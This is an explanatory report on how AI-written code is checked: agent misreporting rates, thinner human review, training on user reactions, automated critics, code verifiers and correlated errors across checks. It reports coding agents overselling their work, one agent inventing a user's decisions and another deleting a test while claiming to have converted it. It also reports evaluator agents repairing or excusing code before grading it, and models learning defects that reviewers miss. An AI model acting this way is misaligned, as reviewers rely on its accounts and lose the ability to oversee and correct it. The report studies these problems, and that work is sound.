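Reviewers of a long change may rely on the agent's summary to decide what to check. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, looked for false or overconfident summaries in 8,600 real coding sessions. More than half of the sessions came from the public dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), collected from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The rest came from Transluce's own work.

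An AI judge read each session and flagged "overselling" if the agent's messages would give a reasonable user a better impression of the work than the evidence supported. It rated a case severe if the misreporting was blatant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model then challenged every severe rating.

| Sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
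| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The often-quoted figure of about 2% therefore applies to the public sessions, and the rate across both groups is about 1%. In one severe case, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen blank answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In another session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it could not convert.

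The large gap between the two groups suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what. The judge may also have missed cases, because Transluce found omissions harder to detect than false statements. The judge has to search the whole session to confirm that an agent never ran a necessary check.

Developers do catch many false reports. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, some of them also from SWE-chat. It counted a problem only if the developer objected, so it left out every false report that the developer believed. Of the 16,118 problems it found, 22.6% involved an agent misreporting its own work. This share grew over time, even though problems became less frequent overall.

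### More code and less review

Agents also change how much code people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double each engineer's merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

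Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review, and people commented on fewer of the changes.

| Share of pull requests receiving | Earlier | By the end |
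|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

A reviewer who approves code without commenting may have checked it carefully and found nothing wrong. But the median reviewer commented on about as many pull requests per month as before, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

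A broader sample also suggests that people are reviewing code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with AI involvement was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared under a different weighting of contributors, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half for both kinds of pull request.

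### Would reverts reveal hidden defects?

Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that revert (undo) an earlier change. This is good evidence against a surge of changes that visibly break the product, but much weaker evidence about hidden defects, because a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. Even then, the team may write a fix instead.

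The revert rate can stay the same even when the defect rate doubles. Suppose 4% of changes are defective, developers notice and trace half of the defects, and they revert half of the changes they trace. The revert rate is then 1%. If 8% of changes are defective but developers notice and trace only a quarter of the defects, the revert rate is still 1%. Developers could well notice fewer defects when fewer of them have read the code.

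He and colleagues point out that growth in the number of pull requests also lowers the revert share. The company's volume grew by about 9% a month, so if a defect takes three months to emerge, its revert is counted as a share of a monthly total about 30% larger than when the faulty change was merged. The revert share would then be about 23% lower than with steady volume.

Many teams repair defects without reverting anything, so He and colleagues also looked at bug fixes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. Over the longer term, they estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers had no issue-tracker data, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They conclude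 that quality did not suddenly drop, but they do not rule out slower or less visible harm.

Baumann and colleagues inspected the code more directly, by running an automated security scanner on it before and after each commit (saved change) in SWE-chat. Commits in which agents wrote more than 99% of the code introduced 0.47 security warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves and 0.15 for code they wrote jointly with an agent. Some of the warnings were for database queries open to the name-box attack described earlier.

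Some of these warnings may be false alarms, and people may give agents different work from what they do themselves. The users interrupted the agent or objected to its output on about half of their prompts, and objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. This frequent correction evidently did not keep the warnings out of the committed code.

### Users' reactions as a training signal

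Such objections can also serve as training data. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team collected 125,528 trajectories from senior engineers at its own company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. An AI judge labelled each reply by the user's reaction to the assistant's previous response. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Users seldom praised good work and usually moved on to the next request.

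The negative reactions were much clearer than the neutral ones. The judge was highly confident in 81.8% of its negative labels but in only 18.7% of its neutral ones. Errors in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6% of the complaints, and misunderstood requests for 21.1%. The judge also rated 98.9% of the reactions as reasonable.

The simplest way to use this data is to fine-tune the model to imitate every response, which gave an average score of 41.8% on three repository-repair benchmarks. Dropping the responses that users disliked lowered the average to 37.2%, perhaps because even a disliked response contains a lot of useful work. Keeping every response, but giving disliked ones 80% of the normal weight and liked ones 120%, gave an average of 44.4%. However, reweighting only changes how strongly the model imitates a response and never teaches it to avoid one.

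The Qwen team therefore used span-level preference training, which is a version of KTO, a method that does not need two competing answers to the same request.

1. **Divide the trajectory.** Each span contains everything the assistant did in response to one user message, and the user's reaction provides its label.
2. **Measure the change.** For each liked or disliked span, the software computes r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the span is under the model in training than under a frozen copy of the starting model.
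3. **Find a reference point.** The software keeps a running average z of r over recent spans.
4. **Adjust the weights.** The loss is −σ(β(r − z)) for a liked span and −σ(−β(r − z)) for a disliked one, where σ is the logistic curve and β controls the strength of the preference. Reducing the loss makes liked spans more likely and disliked spans less likely.
5. **Imitate the neutral spans.** The model learns from these by ordinary fine-tuning, which helps preserve its general coding ability.

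The push against a disliked span is strongest when r equals z. At β = 0.01, the Qwen team's best setting, the push is less than a fifth of its maximum once r is 300 nats below z, so training does little more to suppress a response that has already become much less likely.

On SWE-bench Verified, this method scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Multilingual it scored 7.8 points higher, and on an internal software-engineering benchmark its score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. The repair benchmarks check code with tests, a signal held out from training, so the gains are good evidence that users' reactions contain information about whether code works.

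The method is sensitive to its settings. Doubling β to 0.02 cut the average on the three repair benchmarks from 47.8% to 43.8%, slightly below the best result from reweighting. The model trained on recorded conversations, so it could not try new responses and learn which ones users would let pass. The Qwen team wants to repeat the process, with each improved model generating the conversations for the next round. That would give later models more opportunity to exploit what users fail to notice.

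### Defects users do not notice

The Qwen team regards user judgements as relatively robust because they depend on whether the work was actually useful. This argument is most convincing for defects that users encounter while working, such as a missing delete button or a crash during training. Engineers also objected to some design problems, including how one database divided its records. Other defects give users little reason to complain at the time.

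| Defect | What the user sees at first | When it may come to light |
|---|---|---|
| A database query accepts commands typed by an attacker | Correct results for ordinary names | During a security review or an attack |
| Two simultaneous updates overwrite each other | Correct results when one person tries it | Under heavy use |
| The agent deleted a failing test | Every remaining test passes | When a later change breaks the untested behaviour |
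| The agent copied a function instead of reusing it | The feature works | When someone corrects only one of the copies |

Finding these defects early requires a deliberate search, for example by a security specialist or a critic that checks the code for particular faults. A user who tries the feature once and sees it work will probably move on. The judge then labels the response neutral or positive, and training teaches the model to imitate the response, including the defect.

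Users' reactions can reward code that hides a failure. In the Qwen team's data, a user who reported a login error after the assistant's change produced a negative label. If the assistant had instead written code that caught the error and displayed an empty list, the user might have assumed there was nothing to show and asked for the next feature. That code would have received the better label, even though a visible error gives the user more useful information. A test-based benchmark would expose the difference only if one of its tests made the login fail.

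## How automated critics find defects, and where they fail

A critic is a model that looks for specific defects in code and describes them. Unlike a rubric judge, which checks criteria written in advance, a critic must work out what might be wrong. It could therefore catch defects that users don't notice, such as a database query open to attack, provided it doesn't bury them among false alarms.

### Learning from planted bugs

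*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early critic that OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model. It read only short, self-contained answers and is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why critics are hard to train. A person rating a critique may be unable to check an obscure claim, and may miss the same bug that the critic missed. The researchers therefore planted bugs whose locations the rater already knew.

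1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each one as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made up of their own descriptions. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it left out serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and how helpful it was overall.
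3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings.
4. They then trained the critic against this reward model by reinforcement learning.

Knowing where the bug was helped raters agree on which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated evaluations, probably because the raters' disagreements had produced a poorer reward model.

A search procedure then controlled how many problems the critic reported. The software repeatedly forced the critic to quote another piece of the code and comment on it, kept the most promising versions, and ended up with 28 candidate critiques. It chose the one with the highest value of

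reward-model score + (length bonus × number of quoted passages)

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would produce the best training data.

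In one example, a user wanted a function that opened files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass the check.

CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than paid reviewers, and raters preferred its critiques to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because some didn't know particular software libraries. The researchers expect some people could beat the model. The comparison also favored CriticGPT because most of its training data contained bugs planted in the same way.

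Naturally occurring bugs are a fairer test. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these bugs to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, but the abstract of McAleese and colleagues' paper gives the 63% as a preference over human critiques. People had already caught these bugs, so the test leaves out the ones that people miss.

Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. Raters preferred their critiques to those of unassisted reviewers more than 60% of the time. These teams of reviewer and model invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did alone, but more than people did alone. The reviewers contributed mostly by filtering out false alarms. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, so the teams were no more thorough than CriticGPT alone.

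The experiments did not test whether better reviews lead to better coding models. McAleese and colleagues assumed they would, but warned that a critic could replace some human biases with consistent biases of its own, which training could then amplify.

### Precision and recall

The length bonus adjusts the balance between precision and recall. Precision is the share of a critic's comments that identify a real defect, and recall is the share of the real defects that the critic identifies. Suppose 100 pull requests contain 40 defects, and two critics review them all.

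| | Thorough critic | Selective critic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 150 | 25 |
| Real defects identified | 30 | 20 |
| Precision | 20% | 80% |
| Recall | 75% | 50% |
| Defects missed | 10 | 20 |

Which critic is more useful depends on the cost of a missed defect. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the expected value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

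Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check any comment and loses another 10 to each false alarm. If catching a defect saves an hour, the selective critic saves a net 900 minutes over the 100 pull requests, while the thorough one loses 900. The two are equally valuable if each defect caught saves four hours. Above that, the thorough critic is more valuable, as long as developers keep reading its comments even though four out of five are wrong.

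### A reviewer that can run the code

Trębacz and colleagues describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. Most earlier automated reviewers worked from only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code, but OpenAI's can search the whole repository and run commands. For instance, if a change makes a function return nothing for a missing customer, a reviewer can't tell from the changed lines whether the rest of the program handles that. A reviewer with access to the repository can find the code that calls the function, run it with a missing customer and see whether it crashes.

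When OpenAI gave GPT-5 this access, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Extra information can improve both precision and recall, whereas telling the model to report more or fewer problems only trades one for the other. Further training specifically for code review improved the results again.

OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision because developers stop using a reviewer that is slow or noisy. Trębacz and colleagues recommend favouring recall for checks used in training, where nobody has to read the false alarms and missing a mistake matters more. These checks can also use information about the task that a deployed reviewer lacks. But if a checker regularly raises false alarms about sound but unusual code, the model will learn to avoid writing it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such a checker could become overly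 cautious or stylised.

By October 2025, the reviewer was handling every pull request within OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside it. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written code.

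These response rates measure precision only roughly, because an author may accept a needless change that is easy to make or ignore a correct warning. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code and discovering only after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right. Even experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired as graders found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain.

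Response rates also don't measure missed defects. To estimate recall, OpenAI re-ran the reviewer with varying amounts of computation on problems that people had already confirmed. It found many of them using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. However, as computation was reduced, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. Because an earlier reviewer had found these problems, the test could not measure how many defects both versions would miss.

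Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams may treat a review without comments as proof that code is safe. The selective critic in the worked example missed half of the defects, so code that it passes without comment could easily still contain some. OpenAI has seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix, which is encouraging, but a bug fix, like a revert, happens only if somebody notices the defect.

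The coding model may also learn to write defects that the reviewer doesn't catch. Codex uses the same underlying model to generate and review code, so both may miss the same defects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that the same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 of 248,641 agent-written pull requests that had received an AI review.

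OpenAI has no direct way to measure such gaming. It compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in human code, and reports that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. This comparison would probably reveal a sudden collapse in the reviewer's performance, but a gradual decline in useful comments on Codex's code could mean either that the code contains fewer defects or that the reviewer is missing more of them.

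### How many defects current reviewers catch

Independent benchmarks estimate recall by giving reviewers changes with known defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of these bugs and nearly half of the most severe ones. All four models tested had higher recall when they criticised and revised their own reviews.

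Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. The judges counted any constructive suggestion as useful, including advice on style. A developer who chose a reviewer by how useful its comments seemed could therefore pick one that misses almost every serious defect. Pereira and colleagues conclude that these agents should assist human reviewers and not decide which changes to merge.

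More recent models do better. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging a change and 64.2% of those they found afterwards, counting only its top five comments. The drop suggests that bugs that get past people also tend to be harder for the agent. The 64.2% figure is the better comparison with *CR-Bench-v2*, whose bugs had also escaped review. It is about twice the *CR-Bench-v2* result, though the two benchmarks differ in their bugs and scoring as well as in the models.

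Higher recall may come with very low precision. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 23–29% of the reference issues with two of the models it ran on, but only 7–8% of its comments matched a reference issue. The paper's own tool reached 25–38% precision by discarding comments that the changed code directly contradicted, but its recall was 12–20%. This measure counts a comment as wrong if it identifies a real problem missing from the reference list, so true precision may be higher.

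Incomplete reference lists also affect estimates of recall. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that tools including Codex and Claude Code identified about 40% of the issues human reviewers had raised. This figure excludes any issues the tools found that the reviewers had missed, though finding such issues is often the reason for using a tool.

Companies' own figures can look much better because they measure different things. Anthropic runs a team of reviewing agents on nearly every pull request, according to its announcement *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. But engineers may ignore a doubtful comment without marking it, and the figure does not cover defects the agents missed. Anthropic does not let the tool approve changes automatically.

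### Rewarding a critic for the next attempt

Planting bugs and rating critiques takes a lot of human work. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding a critic when its feedback led to a better program. In their method, CTRL, a coding model that stays fixed during training writes a program, and the critic responds with an analysis, suggested improvements and a verdict. The coding model then revises the program, and the critic receives a reward of 1 if the new version passes every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares several critiques of the same program, so the critic learns which kinds of feedback tend to produce a working revision.

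Xie and colleagues first fine-tuned the critic on example critiques written by a model that had seen the test results. The critic had to learn to produce similar feedback without seeing those results. They then trained it with reinforcement learning. The table shows the effect of one round of feedback on programs for difficult competition problems, as percentages of all programs.

| Critic | Wrong programs corrected | Correct programs broken | Pass rate after revision |
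|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | – | 7.88% |
| Before training | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After fine-tuning | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

After fine-tuning, the critic's feedback fixed more programs, but it also broke about 38% of the programs that had been correct. Reinforcement learning reduced this to about 11%, which accounts for much of the overall gain. With five rounds of feedback, the pass rate reached 16.24%. Five rounds also raised the pass rate of a stronger coding model, GPT-4o, from 20.61% to 25.45%.

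The gains were smaller elsewhere. On basic Python tasks, one round raised the pass rate only from 77.83% to 78.84%. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o improved more with feedback from the untrained critic than from the trained one. Programs revised with the trained critic's feedback also timed out more often there, in 16.61% of cases versus 10.54% for the original programs.

CTRL rewards the critic for the result, not for describing the defect accurately. A critic could earn the reward by misdiagnosing a bug but proposing a different algorithm that happens to work. The trained critic's feedback did lead to much more extensive rewriting than the untrained critic's. A misdiagnosis may be fine when another model makes the revision, but a human reviewer needs to know what is wrong. The reward also depends on the tests, so a defect the tests miss doesn't lower it.

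A critic trained on test results may transfer poorly to everyday work. OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, trained small critics to predict from an agent's trajectory whether its work would succeed. It measured them by AUC, the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that critics trained only on benchmark tasks had an AUC of 0.45–0.48 on real sessions. Critics trained on whether developers merged the change reached 0.58, and those trained on whether the code survived in the project reached 0.69. Survival is still a proxy for quality, because code with a hidden vulnerability can survive for years.

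### Judging code without running it

Some developers want a verifier that predicts whether a program works without running it, because tests are scarce and running code can require an elaborate set-up. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) studied how to train one. They gave models lists of two to five programs for the same competition problem and rewarded them for identifying the only one that passed every test. They trained the models on lists in which the wrong programs failed at least half of the tests, then evaluated them on similar lists and on three harder kinds. The table shows how often models of three sizes picked the correct program after the full training. Guessing would succeed 32.1% of the time.

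| Programs being compared | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| From stronger coding models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Altered to mislead the verifier | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |
| Wrong ones pass 70–90% of tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |

The largest verifier handled stronger coding models and misleading alterations well, but was much less reliable on nearly correct programs. This weakness matters for training because a coding model will produce more nearly correct programs as it improves. The misleading alterations came from a fixed list, so they don't show how well the verifier would handle a coding model that searches for new ones.

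Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed parts of the training procedure one at a time to see what each contributed. Long written reasoning before the answer mattered most for the large model, whose average accuracy was 80.5% with it and 54.3% without. The smallest model depended more on practising on its own current answers. Replacing these with a fixed set of examples lowered its accuracy by 23 points, but lowered the largest model's by fewer than 7. Learning from wrong answers as well as right ones raised accuracy by about 13 points at every size.

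Using a fixed set of examples also cut the cost of training the largest model from about $37 to $7 per step. The cheaper version did as well as the full one on the nearly correct programs, where the verifier was weakest.

In a more realistic experiment, the verifiers chose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 problems. Picking at random solved 15.63% of the problems, the best verifier solved 24.83%, and running the tests solved 26.16%. The best verifier therefore achieved about 87% of the improvement over random selection that running the tests did. The experiment did not train a coding model against the verifier, which would push the model much harder toward programs that the verifier misjudges.

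### How evaluator agents go wrong

Running code is most useful when the task is to build a whole project from a written specification. Solutions may organise the code in different ways, so a test suite written in advance cannot catch all their weaknesses. For such tasks, *The Verification Horizon* describes an evaluator agent that turns the specification into a checklist, examines the project and gives it an overall score. The Qwen team compared the agent's scores with existing test suite results on 104 tasks, using up to four projects per task.

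The team found that the agent often read the code without running anything, and passed programs that looked plausible but did not work. When it did run tests, it tended to check individual functions without starting the whole program, so a project that could not load might still score well. It also often read so much code that it lost track of the relevant parts.

Sometimes the evaluating agent did not judge the project independently. It repaired bugs before grading, or excused failed tests by arguing that the program's behaviour was an acceptable alternative. It also ran the project's existing tests instead of its own, which lets the model that wrote the project choose the tests it is graded on. All these behaviours inflate scores, and in training they would reward the code-writing model for defects that the evaluator had fixed or excused.

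The Qwen team revised the agent's instructions to address one problem at a time. Selection accuracy is how often the agent gave its highest score to the project with the best test results. The last column gives the average difference in test score, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the best project and the one the agent chose.

| Version | Change to the instructions | Selection accuracy | Average loss |
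|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run tests as well as reading the code | 57.9% | 0.086 |
| 2 | Check the whole program from end to end | 63.9% | 0.088 |
| 3 | Do not repair or defend the code | 62.4% | 0.081 |
| 4 | Read only the parts that matter | 67.4% | 0.089 |
| 5 | Follow many further rules and prohibitions | 59.6% | 0.098 |

The Qwen team concludes that moderately detailed rules help but that too many overwhelm the model. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The drop from version 4 to version 5 is only about eight tasks, and in a later comparison one evaluator model's accuracy varied by about 10 points between runs. Between versions 1 and 4, the agent picked the best project more often but the average loss barely changed, so its wrong picks were worse on average. Its ranking of all the projects did improve steadily up to version 4, and got only slightly worse with version 5.

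With version 4's instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of four evaluator models, with a selection accuracy of 70.4%. Yet the projects it scored 8 or above, the threshold for acceptable overall quality, averaged only 0.615 on the reference tests. Some of those tests may check details that the specification left open, but a gap this large suggests that many of the accepted projects had real defects.

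The best evaluator for one purpose may not be the best for another. Qwen 3.7 Plus had a selection accuracy of 67.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 54.5%, but the projects that DeepSeek accepted had slightly better test results. Filtering examples for fine-tuning mainly requires keeping bad projects out, while reinforcement learning requires a consistent ranking of all the attempts, with enough difference between their scores for the policy to learn from.

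Despite its errors, the evaluator was useful as a filter. The Qwen team fine-tuned a model on 9,139 attempts that the evaluator had scored at 8 or above, which raised the model's score on building whole projects from 11.41 to 23.52. Training on the same number of randomly chosen attempts raised it to 21.61. Training on all 19,050 available attempts, without the evaluator, raised it slightly more, to 24.75, but took more computation.

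## Ways to combine signals, and when combination helps

Tests, reward models, AI judges, critics and human reviewers all accept some defective programs. Combining them helps to the extent that one rejects defective programs that another accepts. For example, a developer might reward a program only if a test suite, a critic and a reviewer all accept it.

### The arithmetic of independent checks

Suppose the three checks wrongly pass 20%, 10% and 15% of defective programs. If their errors are independent, meaning a defective program that passes one check is no more likely than any other to pass the next, then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.3% of defective programs pass all three.

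Now suppose that 5% of defective programs pass all three checks, perhaps because none of the checks covers what happens when two users save a record at the same moment. Each check's own error rate can stay the same, but the combined rate cannot fall below 5%. Errors that several checks make on the same programs are called correlated errors.

Requiring every check to pass also rejects some correct programs. If the checks wrongly reject 5%, 10% and 10% of correct programs, again independently, together they reject about 23%. Overlap would reduce this loss, to as little as 10% if the checks rejected the same correct programs.

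The table follows 1,000 attempts, 100 of them correct, as the developer adds checks one at a time. The fourth check has the same error rates as the third. In the "5% shared" columns, 5% of defective programs pass every check, and the checks' errors on the rest are independent.

| Checks required | Correct programs accepted | Defective accepted, independent errors | Defective accepted, 5% shared | Defective share of all accepted, 5% shared |
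|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 180 | 180 | 65% |
| 2 | 86 | 18 | 52 | 38% |
| 3 | 77 | 3 | 46 | 37% |
| 4 | 69 | 0.4 | 45 | 39% |

A new check improves the mixture only if it rejects a larger share of the defective programs than of the correct ones among those the existing checks accept. When errors are independent, every check in the table easily meets this condition. With the shared 5%, adding a third check barely improves the mixture, and adding a fourth makes it worse.

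About 98% of the defective programs that pass all three checks belong to the shared 5%, so training mostly rewards defects from this group. As the policy produces more of these defects, the combined false-pass rate rises above the 5% that the developer measured at the start.

The developer cannot learn any of this from the checks' separate error rates. They have to run all the checks on the same set of programs with known defects and count how many programs pass every check. If none of 300 programs passes them all, the combined error rate for that kind of program is probably below 1%.

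### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies is an obvious way to seek independent errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance.

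Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. Errors also overlapped more between accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for those factors. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially related ones. Replacing a critic with a better one from another company may therefore reduce the number of errors without making the remaining ones independent.

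Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of judges loses in this way. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

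All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On a second dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or using a statistical model of their error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct label and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the number of effective votes was similar, at 2.0, on a separate task that involved choosing the better of two responses.

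Evidence from code is more mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for competition problems and found that the stronger models' failures were less correlated. This is the opposite of the pattern on multiple-choice questions. The two studies measure different things, since a program can be wrong in far more ways than an answer to a question with four options. The programs' failures still had shared causes, including numbers too large for their storage type and algorithms too slow for large inputs.

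Combining signals helps less when their errors are correlated, but it may still help. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using different models, agent software and programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

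Even so, taking the majority output of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131, and 68% of all possible trios never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one per million. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Verifiers such as a test writer, a critic and a reviewer may likewise misread the same ambiguous instruction in the same way.

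### When one model writes and checks the code

A coding model and its critic may share an underlying model as well as an instruction, as they do in OpenAI's Codex. The same misconception that led the coding model to write a bug can then lead the critic to approve it.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs for three collections of Python tasks. For each task, they kept a faulty program that failed few of the benchmark's own tests. They had models write new tests, either from the task description alone or after the faulty code. Tests written from the description alone detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code detected about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

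Some tests expected the faulty code's wrong output, apparently because the model had seen that code. A developer can avoid this by having the model write tests in a fresh session, with only the task description. A critic has to read the code, but it could first write down what the program should do. Neither precaution changes the model's weights, so neither removes a misconception that the model would bring to any session. Even tests written without the code in view detected only 25% of the faults, although Konstantinou and colleagues had selected faults that were hard to expose.

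### Tests, judges and human experts compared

Another way to diversify is to use different kinds of evidence, since running a program, reading it and knowing what its users need can each reveal a different defect. *The Verification Horizon* compares verifiers on scalability (whether they can produce verdicts with few enough resources for training), faithfulness (how much of the user's intent the verdicts reflect) and robustness (whether the verdicts stay reliable on unusual inputs and under optimisation pressure).

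| Verifier | Scalability | Faithfulness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Strong | Weak, because they cover only a thin layer of intent | Fairly strong |
| AI judges | Strong | Strong | Weak, because an improving policy can exploit them |
| Human experts | Weak | Strong | Strong |

The Qwen team argues that no existing verifier has all three qualities, and that developers need to combine several verifiers and keep rebuilding the system as the policy improves. The team's ratings are broad judgements, not measured error rates. The two higher robustness ratings also need qualifying, because agents can tamper with tests and human reviewers can miss many defects.

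The comparison suggests running tests on every attempt, using judges to assess qualities that tests leave out, and having experts examine a small sample. All three can still miss the same faults. None is likely to catch a rare timing fault, for example, unless somebody deliberately looks for it.

### Four rules for combining scores

A developer with several signals has to turn them into a reward. For example, program A might score 1 on tests, 0.2 on security and 0.3 on readability, while program B scores 0.5 on all three.

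| Rule | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Require at least 0.4 on every score | Rejected | Accepted |
| Maximise the test score, with the others at 0.2 or more | 1 | 0.5 |
| Maximise the test score, with the others at 0.4 or more | Rejected | 0.5 |

Adding or averaging signals lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. That is reasonable for two aspects of style, but not for correctness. Suppose a developer adds a test result of 0 or 1 to three quality scores. A program that fails the tests and scores 0.9 on each quality gets 2.7, while one that passes and scores 0.5 on each gets 2.5.

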